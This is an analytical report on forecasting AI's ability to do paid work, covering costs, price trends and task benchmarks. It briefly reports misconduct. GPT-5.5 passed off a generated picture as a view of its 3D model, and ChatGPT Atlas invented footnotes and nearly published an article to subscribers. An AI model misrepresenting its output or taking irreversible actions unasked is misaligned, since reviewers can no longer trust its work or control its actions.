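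The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The scores of OpenAI's own models had risen roughly linearly over time. All the models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours. They were also given thorough instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut these to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. If an employer has to write the longer version, the time spent writing it adds to the cost of the attempt.

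An expert needed an average of 404 minutes for a task, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing the AI's product took 109 minutes, or $86, and running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. The break-even success rate is therefore about 24%, close to the rate for the accounting firm's reports. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost if the expert tries the model once and does the task unaided if the result isn't good enough, and the cost if the expert keeps trying the model. In the table, 1.18 means the work would cost 1.18 times as much without AI, and a number below 1 means the work costs more with AI.

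| Model | Win rate | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries | Speed, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 1.12 |

Using GPT-4o loses money, while using GPT-5 saves about 15%, as the formula predicts. GPT-5 would appear to be 474 times cheaper than the expert if one ignored reviews and failures, but the cost of having someone read the result removes almost all of that advantage.

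The estimated savings from repeated tries are probably too high. The calculation gives each new attempt the same chance of success as the first, but METR's results for GPT-5 showed that a model may fail at some tasks every time. On such tasks, an expert could keep trying and reviewing without ever succeeding. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect the estimate is too low, because experts can improve their instructions after seeing a bad result and will learn to review faster. Both errors are plausible, which is a reason to rely on the figures for a single try.

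Work that loses to an expert's can also still be usable. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing products, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the expert's, and rated only about 29% of them as bad or worse. An employer who just needs something usable could count roughly four fifths of GPT-5's products as successes, rather than only the 39% that didn't lose.

But they rated about 3% of the losses, or nearly 2% of all tasks, catastrophic, for example because the AI had insulted a customer or given a wrong diagnosis. An employer who skipped the review would save about $360 a task, but would lose all of that saving if each catastrophe cost $20,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this cost. Their results support using such a model with an expert at hand, but provide little support for using it alone.

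These scores come from models that are more than a year old. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran the GDPval tasks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer turns should make an attempt cheaper and faster, but GPT-5's attempts were already so cheap that this can hardly change the break-even point. A higher success rate or a quicker review would change the savings much more. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That is a higher bar than 24%, so many uses of AI could still be profitable.

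### How fast the price is falling

The AI's price matters little in any of these examples. If the accounting firm's model were free, the threshold for reports would fall from 25% to 20%, and the threshold for payments would barely move. Price becomes important when an attempt costs a large part of the wage, as it did when o3 solved $5 puzzles for $27 each. Forecasters then need to know how quickly the price will fall, and published estimates differ widely.

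AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a short word or a few letters. A task costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, and these two numbers can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. By December, GPT-5.2 could match this with 5 million, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive.

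Token prices for low-end models have fallen steeply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a drop from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024 for models as good as GPT-3.5. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

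Epoch AI reported an even higher estimate in September 2026, with the price falling thirteenfold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman took the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens it used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives one of their examples, in which the cost of reaching the same level of performance on hard science questions fell from 30 cents a question with o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in less than 18 months.

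AI costs fall fastest for new abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of reaching a given test score drops by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. They also warn that companies may train models specifically for these tests, and that a good test score isn't the same as useful work.

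In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates that the price of a token at constant capability fell far more slowly between January 2025 and July 2026, by about 40% a year, or less than twofold. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from its results on 64 benchmarks. The statistical uncertainty runs from about 10% to 59% a year. Half the decline came in two months when new models went on sale, and there was no decline in the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI did not cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% until July 30 (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

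One reason for the gap is that Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. This explains only part of the gap, because when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the falling number of tokens per task and from the choice of tests.

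Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but in November 2026 he withdrew the result he had published. His estimates range from a rise to a fall, depending on the months and method, and the margin of error always includes no change. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also can't refute Emberson and Roodman's estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models on which that estimate depends.

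The price of the cheapest adequate model is the better guide to when AI will be able to do a task profitably, because an employer needs only one adequate model. This favors the estimates that prices fall five- to thirteenfold a year. But these estimates are based on the cost of answering exam questions, and nobody has comparable price data over time for jobs such as closing a company's books.

### Long tasks at human wages

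The price of old abilities can fall while the price of new ones rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models was growing three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were getting larger and doing more reasoning. Ord asked what this means for METR's time horizon in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). If the longest tasks that AI can do are also very expensive, the horizon will include them some time before it is worth paying AI to do them.

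Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of task each model could handle against the money spent on running it. He divided the cost by the time the task takes a human, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120. Each model was cheapest at a particular task length, where rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, and its rate rose on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

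By the break-even formula, even if checking its work cost nothing, GPT-5 needed a success rate of only 11% on the 45-minute tasks but 100% on the two-hour ones. Ord cautions that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the true prices could be several times lower. More recent prices also look more favorable to AI. Artificial Analysis measured $7.09 per coding task for GPT-6 Astra at its most expensive setting, about what Ord's engineer earns in three and a half minutes.

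Even if the early prices were right, the delay they imply depends on how fast prices fall. If AI does a task for $350 an hour, its price must fall by about two-thirds to match the engineer's. That takes five months if prices fall thirteenfold a year, eight months if they fall fivefold, and about two years at Zhu's rate of 40% a year. Epoch AI made a similar argument in reply to Ord, using the example of a job that AI can at first do only for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the job costs $500 two years later.

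Ord's larger worry is that the delay will grow, because hourly costs may be rising with each generation of models. Hourly costs rise only if the cost of running the best models grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do. METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days mean that task length has grown roughly four- to seventeenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' range for costs is three- to eighteenfold. The two ranges are nearly the same, so we can't tell from them which is growing faster. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* adds that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. If so, employers could accept some rise in the hourly rate.

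*Agent economics*, a forum post, uses Ord's constant-hazard model to argue that cheaper AI will hardly help with long tasks. Suppose checking is free, the AI costs $10 an hour and the engineer costs $120. The AI is then cheaper than the engineer on tasks up to 3.6 times its 50% horizon. Cutting its price to $1 raises that limit to only 6.9 times. But success rates on real tasks fall more slowly than this model predicts. Under a simple version of METR's logistic curve, with its slope, b, set to 1, the same price cut raises the limit from 11 to 119 times the horizon.

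The post's conclusion looks more plausible, though, once checking costs something. If checking costs 24% of the wage, as in GDPval, the AI must succeed at least 24% of the time to be worth using, even if the AI itself is free. On the same logistic curve, cutting the price from $10 to $1 then raises the limit only from 2.1 to 3.0 times the horizon. To raise it much further, employers would need an AI with a longer horizon or a cheaper way to check its work.

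## Testing AI on samples of paid work

The most direct way to find out how much work AI can do is to give AI models a sample of real work and ask people who know the job whether they would accept the results. A forecaster can repeat this with older and newer models and extend the trend in success rates to the level the work requires. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of why AI fails, but the predicted date depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample and which curve is fitted to the results.

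GDPval is one such sample. Two others lead to quite different forecasts. On one, AI already does most tasks acceptably but is improving slowly. On the other, AI failed nearly every task in late 2025 but has improved very fast since.

### Job tasks from the Labor Department's list

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a paper by MIT researchers revised in July 2026, began with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 (63%) on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each selected task into cases of up to about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. For example, the task of reporting equipment faults might become a case in which a pump has failed twice in a month and the technician has to explain why.

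The results so far cover 12,078 cases from 6,648 tasks. The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each judge confirmed that a case was realistic and typical of the task, graded answers from five models by how a manager would see them, and estimated how long the work would take a person. The researchers didn't tell the judges that AI had written the answers. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates.

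Across roughly 60,000 grades, the models' answers were usable without edits 60% of the time. They were at least as good as an average worker's answers 50% of the time, and better 27% of the time. The rate of usable answers ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The researchers tested only the parts of a repairer's job that produce text, so the 69% rate doesn't mean that AI could do most of that job.

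All the graded answers came from models, so nobody knows how often the same judges would have accepted a colleague's answer. If they would have rejected one in ten of those, an AI whose answers were accepted 90% of the time would already match people.

### Success by length and date

The researchers describe the results with a logistic curve like METR's, with an added term for the model's release date:

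success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + δR + β × log10 T))

Here T is the time the task takes a person, R is the model's release date in years, and α sets the starting level. The sum α + δR + β × log10 T is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure. It is zero at a success rate of 50% and positive above that. Each year of progress adds δ to it, and each tenfold increase in task length adds β, which is negative.

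In the MIT data, β is only −0.27, so a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks will succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks. The same calculation on METR's data gave a β of −1.08, which would lower the ten-hour success rate to 34%. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed this result. The judges' time estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. The researchers think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks are mostly programming and research problems with fixed answers, while theirs draw on many kinds of knowledge.

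The format may be another reason, because it probably made the long tasks easier than their real counterparts. A week's work usually involves finding files, asking colleagues and changing plans, and a self-contained case of 150 words leaves all of that out. However, the researchers also asked the models to answer in no more than 700 words, and they point out that this limit should have hurt performance on long tasks the most, making the curve steeper.

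A flat curve also makes the time horizon a misleading measure of progress. In the MIT data, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, broadly in line with METR's faster estimates, but the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. Both figures describe the same progress, because doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. A model whose success rate rises by about two points on every task therefore doubles its time horizon. For this reason, the researchers prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

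### Why near-perfect success comes later

On the curve, the success rate of the best models in the second quarter of 2024 falls from 67% for tasks that take a person about six minutes to 44% for tasks that take about five days. For tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in that quarter to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The reported annual gains of 8 to 10 percentage points imply a δ of about 0.4, which means the odds of success grow by roughly half each year.

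A model that succeeds 70% of the time has 2.3 successes per failure. If that ratio grows by half each year from the third quarter of 2025, the success rate will pass 90% around the start of 2029 and be about 93% a year later. It will not reach 99% until late 2034, almost six years after passing 90%. Gains shrink as the success rate nears 100% because the rate, p, rises by about δ × p × (1 − p) a year, where δ is the yearly growth in the natural log of the ratio, about 0.41. That is ten points a year at 50%, but less than four at 90% and under half a point at 99%.

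The researchers' own projection for 2030 is a success rate of 88% to 97% for minimally sufficient answers, 85% to 96% for the quality of an average worker, and 78% to 91% for better-than-average work, depending on task length. They expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality by about 2035. These figures are somewhat higher than a constant halving time would give, because on a logistic curve failures halve faster as the success rate rises. With a δ of 0.4, the halving time shrinks to about 1.7 years as the success rate nears 100%. But going from 30% failures to 1% still takes almost five halvings.

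The researchers describe the projection as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, even though growth in computing power may slow. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because the forecast concerns the top of the curve, while nearly all the observations lie in the middle, where most reasonable curves look alike. The researchers tried one alternative curve and got similar dates.

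### Waves, tides and warning time

The paper's title refers to two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow range of task lengths. People who do those tasks get little warning, and people whose tasks take much longer don't notice a change yet. In a rising tide, the success rate varies little with task length, so AI improves on short and long tasks together. Workers can see the change coming for years, but few can escape it by moving to longer tasks.

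In the MIT data, models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

One measure of warning time is how long the success rate on a kind of task takes to rise from 10% to 90%, an increase of 4.4 in log-odds. At the pace of the MIT study, this takes about 11 years. With the slope the researchers found in METR's data and a time horizon that grows tenfold a year, it takes about four years, which is much less warning but still rather slow for a wave.

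These are averages, however, and AI's performance on a particular task can change much more suddenly. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and each month AI goes overnight from always failing at one of them to always succeeding. The average success rate would rise steadily, by one percentage point a month, but each worker would still be taken by surprise. METR's repeated runs suggest that progress is partly like this, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length. Governments can plan around the average, but it is much less useful to an individual worker.

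### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects instead of short written cases. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the product a professional made. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

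The work is more visual than in most tests of AI. One brief asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to go with a recorded voiceover. Mazeika and colleagues chose this mix because earlier tests concentrated on programming, research and writing, which make up a much smaller part of real freelance work.

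Evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's and count it as a success if it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators vote on each product, and their agreement is 94.4%. High agreement was easy to reach when the test began because almost every AI product failed. Two evaluators who each accepted one project in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be better evidence of reliable judgments now that the best model succeeds at a large share of the projects.

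When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, succeeded at six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many of the failures were basic, including amateurish drawings, videos that stopped too early and files that would not open. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%.

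*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, gives the most recent score. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the November 10 ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), is dated November 9.

Better models account for only part of this rise. At the launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more generous setup for the models tested in July: a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. This is closer to how a firm would use the models, but it means the scores from October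 and July aren't directly comparable.

The larger budget also raises the success rate AI needs to be worth using. If Fable 5 spent all $150 on a project worth $200, it would have to succeed at least 75% of the time to be worth trying, before counting the cost of checking its work. For a $633 project, it would have to succeed at least 24% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings that gives each project to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who completes it successfully. Their formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed, so it will overstate what an employer saves.

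Human grading makes the test slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, which had succeeded at 3.3% of projects. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a success rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave it 8.3%. A forecaster who relied on the judge would have concluded that the success rate had grown almost sixfold since the older models, when it had grown two and a half times. One reason for the error is that some flaws are visible only to a judge that opens the files and inspects them. For example, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a real view of the model.

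### Two ways to extend the trend

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months. This fits the past results, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, in a little over a year. If that rate continued, the score would be 83% in February 2027 and reach 100% in early March. It can't go above 100%, so the growth has to slow down by then.

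The score could grow exponentially at first because success was rare. At 2.5%, the success rate and the odds of success are almost the same number, so if the odds double, the success rate nearly doubles too. At 41.3%, doubling the odds raises the success rate only to 58%. A forecaster can allow for this by drawing a straight line through the log-odds instead of the success rate:

months to threshold = (L1 − L0) / g

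Here L0 is the log-odds today, L1 is the log-odds at the threshold and g is the growth per month. The log-odds were −3.66 in October 2025 and −0.35 on November 10, 2026, so they grew by about 0.27 a month. At that rate, they would reach 2.20 (a 90% success rate) nine and a half months later, in late August 2027, and 4.60 (a 99% success rate) in late May 2028.

A line through two points depends heavily on which two points are chosen. The table lists the launch at the end of October 2025 and the July score four months before the November score.

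| Points used | Growth in log-odds per month | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 and July 2026 | 0.24 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| October 2025 and November 2026 | 0.27 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| July 2026 and November 2026 | 0.33 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| October 2025 and November 2026, without Fable 5.2 | 0.19 | May 2028 | June 2029 |

A forecaster who drew the trend line in July would have expected about 33% in November, so progress since July has been faster than the earlier trend. A line drawn through only the points since July reaches 90% about two months earlier and 99% more than three months earlier.

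But the acceleration comes from a single model, Fable 5.2. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% on the November list, barely above the July record. Without Fable 5.2, the best November score would be 21.3%, and the projected date for 90% would be nine months later. The forecast should still include Fable 5.2, but the line from July to November shouldn't be treated as a steady trend, because most of the rise came with one release.

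The starting point is also uncertain because it rests on only six successes. Chance could easily have produced three or ten, and that alone would put the 90% date anywhere from early July to late October 2027. The change in tools and budget also affects the forecast. If the best agent of October 2025 would have scored 5% under the July arrangement, the line through the November score reaches 90% in November 2027 instead of August. Since the budget went up, this correction can only make the forecast later.

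Extending any of these lines also assumes that the success rate can approach 100%, but some projects may have flaws in the brief or the grading that make success nearly impossible. Success means matching or beating the professional's product, and a second freelancer of equal skill would not do that every time. Since neither freelancer is better on average, the second would succeed at least half the time, so AI would equal the freelancers at a success rate somewhere between 50% and 100%. The line through the first and last scores passes 50% in December 2026. AI may therefore equal the freelancers on these projects well before it reaches 90%, though nobody has reported how a second freelancer scores.

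### Why the two forecasts differ

The MIT study projects 90% success around 2029 and near-perfect success around 2035, while the Remote Labor Index suggests 2027 and 2028 for the same levels. The log-odds of success grow by about 0.4 a year in the MIT data and 3.2 a year in the index, eight times as fast.

The main reason may be that the two trends cover different periods. The MIT researchers tested models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and the Remote Labor Index began in October 2025. Progress may have sped up in between, and grading this year's models on the MIT tasks would be a good test. The MIT trend is holding if the best models succeed at 80% of the tasks or less, but its forecast is several years too late if they succeed at 95%.

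Grading errors could also contribute. If judges in the MIT study sometimes rejected good answers and accepted bad ones, the measured success rate would change less than the true rate, both over time and with task length. AI systems may also have failed many freelance projects because of a few shared weaknesses, such as difficulty using design software or checking their own work. Fixing one of those weaknesses can turn many failures into successes at once, which happens less easily with unrelated written tasks.

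The index does agree with the MIT study about task length. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower, and if anything slightly higher, on projects that took professionals longer. A time horizon would therefore make little sense for this sample. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

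This also weakens the link between a flat curve and a long warning. At the index's pace since its launch, success would rise from 10% to 90% in about 16 months, even though task length hardly affects it. The amount of warning therefore depends on the pace of improvement (δ) as well as on the effect of task length (β).

### What the samples leave out

Neither sample includes much conversation. Scale Labs says the index excludes work with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. In both tests, the AI gets everything it needs at the start, while a freelancer often has to find out that the client wants something different from what the brief says. Never asking questions therefore doesn't lower a model's score, although it could lose the client in practice.

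The index also lacks work that takes months. Its largest projects took professionals more than 100 hours, but Mazeika and colleagues excluded work whose results appear only after a wait, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the parts of a web service that users don't see. Only 43 of Upwork's 64 categories met their criteria, and the final sample covers 23.

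Physical work is absent from the index and almost absent from the MIT study, where a task could qualify if a language model helped with part of it. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, we can count as failures all the tasks that GPT-4 screened out. If AI succeeded at 93% of the other 63%, it could do about 58% of all O*NET tasks. That is still a majority, but the estimate is generous because it counts partly physical tasks as done once the text is written. It also gives equal weight to a task that fills a nurse's whole day and one that comes up twice a year.

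A sample can also miss tasks that nobody thought to list. The accounting firm's records might show that someone prepared a tax return but not that she noticed the client was about to miss a different deadline. Freelance projects include less of this unlisted work than ordinary jobs do, because the client has already decided what needs doing and described it well enough for a stranger to do it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the index and on GDPval to rise along with AI's real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can take over a whole profession. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), supports this argument, because even the AI with the highest score on the index fell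 short.

A fixed sample also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. The index consists of projects people completed before its launch, so a model could reach 99% on them while failing at many of the projects clients are posting by then.

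Drawing a new sample every year would fix this but create another problem. Suppose AI can do 90 of the 100 kinds of project on a platform, and clients stop hiring people for those 90. If a forecaster then samples the remaining kinds and any new ones, the success rate may fall close to zero, even though AI took over most of the original work that year. A forecaster therefore needs the success rate on the old sample, to track how much of the original work AI can do, as well as the rate on the new sample, to estimate how much of the work people are still paid for AI could take over next.

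## From single tasks to whole occupations

The gap between doing most tasks and doing most jobs can be large. Suppose that a job consists of 20 tasks, and that each has a 95% chance of being one that AI can do well enough for the employer. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI covers the whole job is:

0.95^20 = 0.36

Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks, and AI has a 95% chance of being able to do each task, independently of the others. AI would then be able to do about 95% of all tasks, but every task in only 36% of jobs. Twenty tasks per job is realistic, since *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks in O*NET's 1,016 occupations, an average of between 18 and 19 each.

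Small differences in task coverage make a large difference to the share of jobs AI can fully cover. If AI covers 90% of tasks, it fully covers 12% of 20-task jobs, and at 99% it fully covers 82%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* projects success rates of 88% to 97% for 2030. If we treat those rates as the chance that AI covers each task, it would fully cover between 8% and 54% of these jobs.

AI can do half of all tasks when coverage is 50%, but the same calculation implies that it can't do half of all jobs until coverage reaches 96.6%. If the uncovered share halves every two years, like the accounting firm's failure rate, coverage will take almost eight years to rise from 50% to 96.6%.

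### When the gaps cluster

Tasks in the same job usually aren't independent. Most of a bookkeeper's tasks involve documents and most of a roofer's involve climbing onto a roof, so an AI that can do one of the bookkeeper's tasks can probably do many of the others. Suppose AI covers 99% of the tasks in four fifths of jobs and 79% in the rest. The average is still 95%, but AI now covers 66% of jobs completely. In the extreme case, where AI can do either all of a job or none of it, it covers 95% of jobs completely.

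The tasks that AI can't do could also be spread evenly across jobs. If every job contained one, such as calming an angry client, AI could do 95% of tasks but no whole job. Some evidence supports this pattern too. Actuaries spend most of their time on calculations that suit a language model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that actuaries also negotiate terms, explain contract changes to customers and testify before public agencies.

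If AI can do an average of 95% of tasks across jobs, the share of jobs it can do entirely could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. A forecaster has to know how the remaining tasks are spread across jobs, which a single score on a sample of tasks can't show.

### The O-ring argument

Even a job that is mostly automated may become more valuable to the person who holds it. The argument goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

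value of the product = V × q1 × q2 × … × qn

V is the value if every task is done perfectly, and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. One badly done task reduces the value of all the others.

Suppose an audit has ten steps and is worth $1,000 if all of them are perfect. An accountant who does each step at 90% quality produces $349 of value. If AI takes over nine steps and does them at 99%, the audit is worth $822. Improving the accountant's one remaining step from 90% to 95% used to add $19, and now it adds $46.

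Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). They add that workers can use the time AI saves them to do their remaining tasks better. Workers' incomes can therefore rise while AI takes over much of their job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that studies that add up the tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

If AI can do 90% of an occupation's tasks, that doesn't necessarily mean 90% unemployment, because people can still work on the remaining tasks. But this doesn't protect everyone in the occupation. If one accountant can now complete ten times as many audits, clients have to want ten times as many for all the accountants to keep their jobs. The protection also ends abruptly when AI learns to do the accountant's remaining step. That step is worth most just before then, so rising pay doesn't mean full automation is far away.

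Evidence from current use fits the model but doesn't prove it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. They caution that gains on some tasks may do little for science overall if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* describes a study by Anthropic's economists that found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. But slow adoption would produce the same result. In computer and mathematics occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, while the study's measure of actual use covered 33%.

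### Reorganizing the work

The O-ring model takes the list of tasks as given, but firms can change it. Suppose AI can do everything a bookkeeper does except sort the paper receipts that clients bring in. The firm can wait for a robot that sorts paper, or it can tell clients to photograph their receipts. If firms can get rid of one task in each 20-task job this way, the share of jobs that AI can take over rises from 36% to 74%. If they can get rid of two, it rises to 92%.

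Firms can also pool the work that AI can't do. Suppose 20 accountants each spend 5% of their week on the one task that AI can't do. One accountant could do that task for all of them, so the firm would no longer need the other 19, even though AI still couldn't do the whole of an accountant's job.

How far reorganization works depends on whether someone can do the remaining task without having done the rest of the job. A specialist can sign for deliveries all day, but one who only phones clients about their accounts may be useless if the calls depend on knowing the accounts well. Reorganization is also slow. American factories, for example, took decades to adapt to electricity. The O-ring argument therefore seems the better guide over a few years, while the case for reorganization looks stronger over a few decades, though neither argument gives a date.

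### Weighting tasks by working time

A plain count of tasks ignores how long each one takes. If AI can do 19 of an accountant's 20 tasks but the last one takes up half the week, it covers 95% of the tasks and 50% of the time. To estimate how much labor AI could replace, a forecaster should use:

time-weighted coverage = sum of s_i × c_i

Here s_i is the share of working time spent on task i, and c_i is 1 if AI covers the task and 0 if it doesn't.

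O*NET asks workers how often they do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations for 876 occupations. They used pairwise comparisons by GPT-5.2 to rank each occupation's tasks by how long they take to do once. They then computed durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day when multiplied by how often people do each task. Where several solutions fit, they chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

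In 64% of occupations, no solution fitted the full ranking, so the researchers dropped the constraints on the shortest tasks until one did. They also asked 52 workers in five occupations to rank their own tasks. The method agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker did. This supports the order of the task durations, but the time shares are rough estimates.

Weighting tasks by the time they take changes estimates of an occupation's exposure to AI a good deal. An earlier method counts the tasks on which a language model could save a lot of time, giving half weight to tasks outside the core of the job. By that count, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, but these tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16% of the therapist's time. For forest and conservation workers, exposure falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of working time. For actuaries,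 it rises from 37% to 89%, because a few long analytical tasks fill most of their day.

Weighting tasks by time removes 11 of the 25 occupations that the earlier method ranks as most exposed. Nine of those 11 are clerical or customer service occupations, in which many of the listed tasks are quick transactions. The 11 replacements include statisticians, economists and computer programmers. Time weights lower the exposure of most occupations but raise it for the most exposed, so we can't correct a plain count of tasks by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

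Weighting tasks by the time they take is still the wrong way to decide whether an employer needs a person at all. Signing off a set of accounts might take five minutes, but the client can't do without the signature. The share of time each task takes also reflects how people worked before AI. An actuary who uses AI to finish calculations sooner may spend the time saved explaining the results to more customers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves warn that a highly exposed occupation may not lose jobs or pay.

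### One researcher's job

Another approach is to examine what prevents AI from doing a single job. A researcher at Epoch AI did this in February 2026 with three tasks from the group's work, chosen to be fairly hard for AI. The researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and counted an attempt as a success only if the result was good enough to use.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code built a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. The second task was to write a newsletter article from supplied data, using Claude Opus 4.5. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again.

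The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack, about two hours of tedious work. Claude couldn't copy all the text at once. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

| Task | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
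|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | mid-2028 |

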